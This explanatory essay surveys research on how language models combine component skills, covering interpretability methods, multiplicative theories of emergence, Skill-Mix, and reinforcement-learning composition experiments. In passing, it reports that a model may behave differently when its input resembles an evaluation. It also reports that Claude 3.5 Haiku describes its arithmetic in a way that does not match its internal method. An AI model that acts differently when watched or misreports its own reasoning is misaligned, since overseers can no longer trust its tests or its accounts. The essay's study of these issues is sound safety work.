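# Mapping how capabilities combine inside a neural network, as a tool for AI safety

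## What it means for a model to combine capabilities

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the data and design the training process, but the model acquires its abilities as training sets the weights, without anyone programming them directly. Mechanistic interpretability studies the weights and internal activity of such networks to explain how they produce their outputs. One unsolved problem in the field is working out which abilities a network uses in a task that requires several, and how one feeds into another. This matters for AI safety because most of the tasks that worry safety researchers have many steps. A developer who could see how the steps fit together might predict a dangerous ability before anyone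 encounters it in use, or remove a part it depends on.

Finding and fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program is an everyday task of this kind. In the standard version, which *SHERLOC* (2026) describes, an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) receives a bug report and a copy of the code, and must propose a repair and verify it. A programmer would probably say that the job needs the following skills:

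- understanding a complaint written in ordinary language;
- reading someone else's code and following the order in which it runs;
- narrowing the search from the right file to the right function;
- thinking of several possible repairs and of the cases each might break;
- writing the new code; and
- checking that the repair works.

The first four items follow the instructions that *A^2Agent* (2026) gives its agent. Some of the skills can be trained or performed separately. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) makes locating the fault a separate training exercise, in which the agent marks the relevant lines with comments and a plan but may not change any code. *SHERLOC* gave repair agents the findings of a separate locating step, and the share of faults they fixed rose by about six percentage points, averaged over the best result in each setting. Locating the fault therefore helps with the repair, but a gain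 of that size still leaves much of the repair dependent on the other skills.

### Capabilities, component skills and composition

A capability is something a model can do reliably under stated conditions, as measured by a test. Average scores can hide large differences in reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts, but no task on all four. Both cases could produce a 60 percent pass rate, but only in the first does the model solve any task reliably.

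*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses probability to define which tasks are within a model's reach. A task is out of reach if the chance of a correct solution is negligible (the cut-off is about 0.023), and within reach if the chance exceeds a margin wide enough to exclude lucky guesses. The right margin depends on the purpose. A company that wants its software repaired needs success on nearly every attempt, while someone with a harmful aim may need to succeed only once. A model that completes a task on 3 percent of independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of completing it at least once in a hundred attempts.

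A component skill is a simpler capability that a larger task draws on. Some researchers say "atomic skill" or "primitive" instead. The term is relative, since a component skill can have components of its own. For example, locating a fault is a component skill of repairing a program, but it has components such as reading code. A composite capability is the ability to do a task that needs several component skills together.

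Composition means joining those skills. Sometimes the result of one becomes the input of another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a small example of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed (4 + 5) * 3. The internal activity for "4 + 5" pushed the model towards the output 9. When the context showed that a multiplication was still to come, the same activity also fed the computation that led to 27. In other cases, several skills act on the same output, as when the last word of a line of verse has to rhyme and make sense.

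A map of composition would show which component skills a model uses when it repairs a program. Some skills that a programmer would list might turn out to play no part. The map would also show how the skills are connected, such as whether the choice of repair depends on the order in which the code runs or only on the wording of the bug report. It would indicate which untested combinations the network's existing parts and connections make possible. Nobody has made such a map for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

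### Why a list of skills is not enough

Suppose a developer had a complete list of 100 component skills and a good test for each. Those skills can form 75,287,520 different sets of five. Testing each set once, at one test per second, would take almost two and a half years, and a single attempt per set would reveal little about reliability. If the skills form a chain, their order matters too, and each set can be arranged in 120 orders, which brings the total to just over nine billion. Testing all 4,950 pairs is manageable, but it would miss any capability that needs three or more skills.

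*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this growth. The test draws k skills at random from a list of N, adds a random topic, and has the model write a few sentences that show all the skills. One example called for self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics in a short passage about duelling. The number of possible sets grows roughly as N^k, and 1,000 skills give more than a trillion sets of five, so most of them cannot have appeared in any training text. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, managed some sets of five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of those successes combined skills and topic in a way that its training data did not contain. Because the training data was secret, they inferred this from how often the skills and topics occur in public text, but the result is still a reason to take untested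 combinations seriously.

A few hundred randomly chosen combinations are enough to estimate a model's average performance on such a test. But safety often depends on one particular combination, and a random sample of 300 out of 75 million has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of including it.

Harmless skills can also combine into a harmful capability. Every skill on the programmer's list is benign, but reading unfamiliar code, working out how it fails and writing something that triggers the failure are also much of what an intruder needs to break into a computer system. A developer who rated the skills one at a time would approve each of them. This is a problem for any risk model that scores the steps of a harm separately, and for decisions about dual-use knowledge. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that add-on packages for agents, also called "skills", can be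 safe individually but unsafe together, though those packages sit outside the network and the component skills discussed here are inside it.

A developer can test a model on a dangerous task directly, without studying how its capabilities combine. This is sensible for dangers that someone has already thought of. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A model may also behave differently when its input resembles an evaluation. The alternative is to analyse the model's internals, but according to the survey this is slow and often incomplete, and the belief that understanding a model makes it safer remains largely untested.

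### The steps people take and the steps the network takes

The programmer's list describes how a person would do the job. Training rewards the right output, which a network can produce by dividing the work differently.

Addition gives the clearest example. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. Asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Internally, though, it used two pathways. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results pick out 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas training directly shapes how it calculates, so its explanation need not match its method.

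The part that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active outside arithmetic problems, for instance in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's publication year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A human list of skills would not include what this part does, and someone who removed it to weaken a model's arithmetic would not expect to damage its citations.

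*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which treats numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it. Someone who had searched the network for a carrying step would have found none and might have concluded that it could not add.

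Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A researcher can start with human concepts and look for the corresponding parts of the network, or divide the network into parts first, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Starting with human concepts is easier, but it can find only what someone thought to look for. The second approach avoids that restriction, but the researcher has to work out how to divide the network.

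### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list then passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A layer contains two kinds of block. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text: each head computes how much a given position should draw on each position available to it, and adds a weighted mixture to the stream. The second is the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. It expands the list of numbers into a longer one, passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result again. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. If h stands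 for the residual stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token list plus everything earlier blocks added. Composition inside the network depends on this, because a later block can take an earlier block's output as input.

Many neurons and attention heads do several jobs. A single neuron often responds to concepts that have nothing obvious in common, so researchers have turned to features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent a recognisable concept. A feature may be spread over many neurons.

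A common explanation for the overlap is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but can fit three directions 120 degrees apart if the network can tolerate some interference between them. Thousands of neurons can fit a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, and the interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with mixed roles have also appeared in networks that had enough neurons to keep every concept separate. Whatever causes the mixing, switching off a single neuron may disturb several unrelated skills.

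A circuit is a small part of a network that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually draw it as a diagram with lines showing how information passes between attention heads, MLP blocks or features.

The weights behind these parts come from more than one stage of training. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. In reinforcement learning, the network produces whole attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the algorithm makes similar attempts more likely. Pre-training can thus familiarise a model with code and bug reports, while reinforcement learning can reward it for completing a repair, and so for combining the skills involved. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities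 or only makes existing skills dependable enough to chain, which matters because the success rates of chained skills multiply.

### Why a causal test is stronger than a correlation

Internal activity that appears whenever a model performs a task is correlated with the task, but it may be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses. To learn whether the behaviour depends on the activity, a researcher has to change it and check whether the behaviour changes too.

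The simplest way is ablation: switch off a part of the network and measure what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is more delicate. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the activity of one part from one run into the other, and leaves the rest of the computation to proceed. The effect of the part is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the part replaced)

where M is a measure of performance, such as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one.

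Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, includes a similar test. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answers Austin, and features for Texas are active as it does so. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model's answer to that question, at least, depended on the state. The activity of the Texas features would not have been enough to show this, because Dallas and Texas occur together in so much text that mentioning one might activate features for the other without affecting the answer.

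Causal tests can also be hard to interpret. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing the circuit impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered input. Few small circuits pass both tests; Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. Networks also contain redundant pathways, so if a model still performs a task after researchers ablate one part, that part may have been irrelevant, or another part may have performed the same function.

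## Theories of how component skills add up to new abilities

Suppose a task needs five component skills, and a model fails the task if any one of them fails. If the failures are independent of each other, the chance of completing the task is the product of the five separate chances:

P(task) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

| Reliability of each skill | Task needs 2 skills | Task needs 5 skills | Task needs 10 skills |
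|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

For the five-skill task, raising every skill by one percentage point adds only 0.3 points to the success rate when the skills are at 50 percent, but about 4 points when they are at 95 percent. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if every skill had improved steadily. A single weak skill can have the same effect. With four skills at 99 percent and the fifth at 10 percent, the model completes the task less than a tenth of the time. Raising the fifth skill to 90 percent increases the success rate to 86 percent.

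Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* as a partial explanation for the abrupt gains researchers have reported as networks grow. They compare a composite capability to a logical AND, which is true only if all its parts are true.

### An experiment with shapes, colours and sizes

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on small diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each training picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. A three-digit code specified which properties the model should draw. The training set contained only four of the eight possible combinations, a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. Of the four missing combinations, three differed from the nearest training example in one property,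 and the small blue triangle differed in two.

During training, the researchers repeatedly generated 50 images for each code and used three simple classifiers to check shape, colour and size. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but it strongly favoured red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to draw blue objects in combinations one step from the training set. Small blue triangles appeared suddenly around the fortieth. Adding the three classifier scores for these triangles gives a smoothly rising curve, while multiplying them gives one that stays low and then rises sharply.

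The result fits the AND account, but the support is weaker than it looks. The researchers defined success as the product of the three scores, so some of the sharpness comes from the definition. The timing also depended mostly on colour, which the model learned last. In another experiment, with photographs of faces, the model learned nearer combinations before distant ones, with one exception that the researchers attribute to an imbalance between men and women in the data. They compare their small models to laboratory mice, in that they can suggest hypotheses about larger systems but cannot settle them.

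The paper also contains a toy model of learning many skills at once. A network has a fixed chance p of acquiring each skill in any training step, acquires the skills independently and never loses one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1 percent, the network needs 230 steps for a 90 percent chance of having one particular skill, 454 steps for a particular set of ten, and 683 for a set of a hundred. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so the network can acquire very large combinations soon after small ones. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model trained for long enough would go through an explosion of capabilities. However, the formula gives only the time needed to learn all the individual skills, and leaves out any further learning needed to combine them.

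### From prediction error to pairs of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) thought it too difficult to analyse how training changes the weights. They instead approached the problem by combining a statistical description of text with scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow.

The theory models text as a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. In the theory, each text needs k skills,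 drawn at random from a long list.

A multiple-choice question, such as "Who feared violence?", tests whether the model has understood a text. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about randomly chosen texts that require that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require both.

The next step connects these questions to ordinary training. Some prediction error is unavoidable, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. Arora and Goyal use the scaling law for a family of models called Chinchilla:

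error = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is unavoidable error, and the rest is excess error, which roughly halves if N and D both grow tenfold. A model that cannot tell who feared violence will also tend to mispredict the words that follow, which adds to its excess error. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that a model's average error on the comprehension questions closely tracks its excess error.

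A low average could still conceal complete failure at some skills, if all the mistakes fell on the texts that need them. Arora and Goyal allow the mistakes to fall in the worst possible pattern and show that the random lines in the graph limit the damage. Say the model fails on a fraction θ of the texts. As long as texts far outnumber skills, at most a fraction α of the skills can have an error rate above β times θ, provided that

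H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ ‖ α)

The left side is the entropy of θ, which measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. Here it reflects how unlikely it is that a fraction α of the skills would receive a fraction αβ of the failed texts' lines by chance. If a model fails on 10 percent of texts and each text needs eight skills, the condition guarantees that at least 80 percent of skills have an error rate no higher than about 31 percent. With 16 skills per text, the limit falls to about 24 percent.

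Arora and Goyal extend the result to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. Each joined text needs 2k skills, which they regroup as k pairs. The model fails on a joined text if it fails on either half, so the failure rate can double. But a tenfold increase in scale halves the failure rate, which cancels the doubling. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight.

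In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens masters single skills from a list of 10,000. A successor trained on 10 trillion tokens would be proficient in most sets of eight skills. There are about 10^32 ways to draw eight skills from the list, so the successor's training data could not have included most of those combinations. They describe emergence as slow, and note that it can look abrupt on charts with a logarithmic scale.

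The theory depends most on the assumption that skills mix at random. Arora and Goyal defend it by pointing out that texts with ambiguous pronouns can be about almost anything, and so require many other skills. Random mixing is plausible for basic language skills, but less so for specialised ones, which tend to occur together in the same few kinds of text. The theory also assumes that test texts resemble training texts. It allows for separate bodies of text, such as news and mathematics, but cannot predict how quickly error will fall in each.

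The step from single skills to pairs has a further weakness. When Arora and Goyal regroup the skills in a double text, one skill in a pair can come from the first half and the other from the second. A model can then get credit for the pair without using the result of one skill in the other, which is the kind of composition that matters in tasks such as repairing a program. The guarantee is also a lower limit that covers most combinations without specifying which ones, so a developer cannot use it to show that a model lacks a particular dangerous combination.

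### Skill-Mix as a test

Skill-Mix grew out of this theory, and both Arora and Goyal worked on it. In this test, a model must show k randomly drawn skills in a short text on a random topic. Yu and colleagues chose 101 skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia and 100 topics that are rare but not obscure. The model received a definition and an example of each skill, could write at most k − 1 sentences, and could revise its first answer. The test is hard for people too, and the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average for a set of four skills.

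An answer earned a point for each skill, plus one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. GPT-4 graded all the models, including itself, and the researchers checked some of the grades. Each model made three attempts at 100 combinations, and the best attempt counted. These were GPT-4's results in 2023:

| Skills required (k) | Full marks | All skills shown | Average share of skills shown | Share multiplied by itself k times |
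|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 70% | 88% | 68% |
| 4 | 52% | 55% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 36% | 38% | 86% | 47% |
| 6 | 29% | 29% | 84% | 35% |

The last column, a rough prediction from the multiplicative account, stays fairly close to the share of answers with all the skills. The gap at five and six skills could mean that using one skill in a short text leaves less room for another. It could also come from the scoring, since Yu and colleagues picked the best of three attempts separately for each measure and gave no credit for skills if the answer failed on topic, sense or length. In the strictest version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer named, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent of sets of five skills. GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, earned full marks on none.

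GPT-4's success with combinations of skills it had probably never seen fits Arora and Goyal's theory, but the results do not test the tenfold rule. The largest of the three Llama 2 models is ten times the size of the smallest and handled somewhat larger sets of skills, but all three had the same training data. Skill-Mix also tests writing, while the theory is about comprehension.

More recently, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used Skill-Mix to test pairs of skills in a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. For larger models there is a related test, Skill²-Bench, by He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, with Arora again among the researchers. It draws on 558 skills in nine areas, including mathematics, coding and planning. Each task has between two and ten steps, every step needs a different skill from the one before, and each depends on the preceding answer.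 The researchers compared accuracy on these chains with accuracy on multi-step questions that use a single skill throughout, in five of the areas:

| Model | One skill throughout | Skills chained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% |

The strongest models therefore lose only four or five points when they have to switch skills. But these scores are averages per step. A model with an independent 70 percent chance of getting each step right would get all of a five-step task right only 17 percent of the time.

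### Errors that occur together

The product rule can be badly wrong if errors are correlated. If a task needs five skills that each work 80 percent of the time, the rule predicts 33 percent success, because it assumes the skills fail independently. The actual rate would be 80 percent if the skills always failed together, and zero if no two ever failed at the same time.

In practice, several skills often fail together on hard cases. Suppose each skill works 99 percent of the time on easy cases and 61 percent of the time on hard ones, and half of all cases are easy. Each skill then averages 80 percent, but all five work together 52 percent of the time, because nearly all the successes come from the easy cases. Multiplying average success rates along the steps of a cyberattack could therefore underestimate what a model can do to an easy target.

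One reply is to multiply scores within each level of difficulty rather than across all levels. There is also evidence that the plain product works fairly well for pairs of skills. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes 210 questions that each combine two mathematical skills, usually from different branches of the subject. Most models' scores on these questions were close to the square of their scores on MATH, the test that supplied the skills. GPT-4 Omni scored 77.5 percent on MATH, which predicts 60.1 percent on the paired questions, and it scored 60.3 percent.

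The match may be partly due to how the researchers built the set. The experts who selected the questions often picked ones that models had answered wrongly. Humans also edited 62 percent of the final questions, and some of the edits made the questions harder. But three of the five models trained to reason at length before answering beat the prediction, one of them by more than ten points, which the researchers credit to the training. A model that reasons at length may also notice a failed step and redo it, in which case its chance of success is no longer the product of its chances at each step.

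This objection does not apply to Arora and Goyal's proof, which allows errors to fall in any pattern. The proof is more vulnerable if skills cluster in text, and so is the Skill-Mix estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills were new combinations. To reach that estimate, Yu and colleagues multiplied the average frequencies of skills and topics and calculated that at most about 7 percent of the possible combinations appear in the public text. They then compared this figure with GPT-4's success rate of 12 percent. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which they verified only for pairs.

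### Choosing the next skill

Both theories leave out how a model decides which skill to use and when. On Skill²-Bench, He and colleagues found that many errors come from getting this decision wrong. Late in a task, models tend to reuse the skill and answer type from the previous step. For example, a small model that had just solved a geometry problem answered a creative writing step with a short number. For the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step.

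He and colleagues measure how much switching between skills hurts a model by dividing its average accuracy on two skills taken separately by its accuracy when one follows the other, with a small correction to keep the ratio stable. A ratio above 1 means the switch lowers accuracy. The ratio depends on the order of the skills and has little to do with how hard each area is by itself. For example, science questions were comparatively easy, but switching into or out of science was among the hardest switches.

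Training can improve how a model chooses which skills to use. He and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, name the skill it was using before each answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for choosing a sequence of skills about as hard to switch between as the intended sequence. Its score rose from 34 to 68 percent, while a version rewarded only for correct answers reached 59 percent. This suggests that selecting skills is partly a separate ability, although the training also improved the component skills.

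Supporters of the multiplicative account can keep the formula by treating selection as one more factor in the product, but this makes it less useful for prediction. The extra factor depends on which skills are involved and in what order, so forecasters have to test combinations to find it, which the formula was meant to avoid. The factor may also be close to zero, since in some training experiments models that have mastered every component still fail to combine them.

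### Are the jumps an effect of scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other researchers use the word for any ability developers did not explicitly train, whether or not it appears suddenly.

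Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might be an artifact of scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that scores which count only exactly correct answers can jump while the probability the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a benchmark can make steady progress look sudden if it records only whether an underlying score has passed a threshold.

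An exact match on a long answer is a logical AND, because every token must be right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it gives the whole answer correctly 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per token, it does so 60 percent of the time. Okawa and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain emergence, but they consider the smooth curve the misleading one, because a person who asked for a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one.

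Which score to use depends on the question. A program that breaks into a computer usually has to work in full, so an all-or-nothing score is a better measure of the danger, but the smoother score gives earlier warning. When Skill-Mix raised the number of skills required from three to six, GPT-4's average share of skills shown fell only from 88 to 84 percent, while the share of its answers that earned full marks fell from 68 to 29 percent.

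Scoring does not explain every jump, however. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the error on individual examples and in internal activity during a single training run. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once a model's pre-training error falls below a certain point, even when scored continuously.

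Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Schaeffer and colleagues required the total gain across models to be more than 100 times the typical gain from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would reach only 8.5 on that measure, despite the leap from 20 to 90.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that, before claiming an ability has emerged, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them. It also recommends looking for changes inside the network that come before the jump in performance. Barez and colleagues say it is still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

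## Training experiments with known component skills

When a language model gains an ability, researchers usually cannot tell which component skills it already had, or whether its training text contained those skills already combined. They can avoid both uncertainties by inventing the skills. In a typical experiment, they teach a model a few artificial operations, hold back problems that combine them, and test the model on those problems as they train it further. They therefore know the component skills, what the model has practised, and the right answer at every step. They lack this ground truth for a task like repairing a program, where they must partly guess even which skills are involved.

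Most recent experiments of this kind look at reinforcement learning, because researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or amplifies ones a model already has. The answer affects safety testing. If reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities, a developer could find out what a model will be able to do by sampling many answers before training. If it can combine skills into solutions the model almost never produced before, sampling will miss some of them.

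### Creating or amplifying

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for amplification. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

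pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how dependable a model is, while pass@k at a large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. When k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better. When k was in the tens or hundreds, the base models (the same models before that training) overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26 to 43 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent and, in doing so, narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

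With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution by the base model for 24 of them. Programs are also very hard to get right by guessing. The researchers further claim that the base model already contains the trained model's lines of reasoning, but this has less support because they tested it directly on only two problems. They also left open whether much longer training would change the result.

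However, the base models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and may have learned the relevant combinations from it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ruled this out by writing 25 functions that change a string of letters and giving them names, such as "func_16", that don't reveal what they do. One function doubles every letter and another removes the vowels, so applying them in turn changes "cat" to "ccaatt" and then to "cctt".

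The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B the definition of each function and had it work through examples. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and trained the model on what was left, so that it had to learn what each function's name meant. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one group and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

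| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four functions also rose, from 1 to 15 percent, though the model had never practised with more than two. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, most failures on three-function problems came from ignoring part of the problem or misreading how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, the model no longer ignored the combination, and its most common failure was a mistake in applying a single function.

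Yuan and colleagues also ran the pass@k comparison. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as k grew, as it had in the earlier study. On five-function problems, the reinforcement-learning model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. They suggest that the earlier tests mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so reinforcement learning could add little.

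The new ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that could do the puzzle's basic arithmetic solved 17 percent of three-number problems. After it was trained to combine string functions, with no practice at Countdown, it solved 35 percent. A model that had the same training but could not do the Countdown arithmetic failed completely.

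Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had even tighter control because they also chose the pre-training data. They trained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning first made the individual steps more reliable. The network then began to merge several steps into one, either by collapsing a sequence or by doing independent steps together, and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. It eventually solved problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, showed a similar result on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits.

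Other experiments found no such effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on chains of three to five parts if it had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could do each calculation separately. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the string experiment.

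### Qu's two measurements

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do when training begins. Qu proposes measuring two things beforehand.

Full-solution support is the model's ability to produce a complete correct solution at least occasionally. The tester measures it as pass@k, using the largest k that time and money allow. A score of zero means only that successes are too rare to appear in k attempts.

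Component coverage, which Qu calls "atomic primitive coverage", is the success rate of the weakest component skill. The tester divides a correct solution into steps, gives the model the right input for each step, tells it which operation to perform, and records how often it succeeds:

coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

Coverage does not estimate how often the whole task will succeed, unlike the product rule for independent skills. Five skills that each succeed 80 percent of the time have a coverage of 80 percent, even if all five succeed together only a third of the time.

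The two measurements give three regimes, plus a case that calls for checking the measurements:

| Support | Coverage | Regime | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more frequent |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | It can build the combination if some attempts succeed; otherwise the model needs worked examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress |
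| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | It does little until other training supplies the missing skills |
| High | Low | Diagnostic mismatch | The list of components or the tests of them may be wrong, or the model may be using a shortcut |

The boundaries are gradual, so the tester has to choose the cut-offs. Support matters because the training method Qu used has the model make a group of attempts at each problem, then strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and there is nothing to strengthen.

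### The experiment with two operations

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G takes 58204 to 82045 and then to 12045, while the opposite order gives 82048. Each test problem used two to four operations, including both F and G. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate string was right.

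Three small models, with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, each received six different courses of supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Some versions learned only F and others learned both operations separately. Some then saw 100 or 300 worked combinations. All of them went through the same reinforcement learning. The figures are the success rates for a single attempt, before and after that last stage:

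| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

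After separate training on F and G, Qwen3-1.7B performed each operation perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not help. When the model was first trained on 100 worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success rate from 6 to 45 percent. Pass@64 also rose, from 18 to 48 percent, so reinforcement learning did more than make the same few solutions more frequent. After training on 300 combinations, pass@64 was already 89 percent before reinforcement learning, which then mostly improved single-attempt success, as Qu expected for the amplification regime.

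Gemma-3-1B did not fit the forecast. After separate training on F and G, it too failed all the test problems, but reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 48 percent. Qu later found in the training records that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and at that rate all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail nearly two times in three. The test may therefore have missed a low but nonzero success rate. This explanation is plausible, but Qu found it only after seeing the result.

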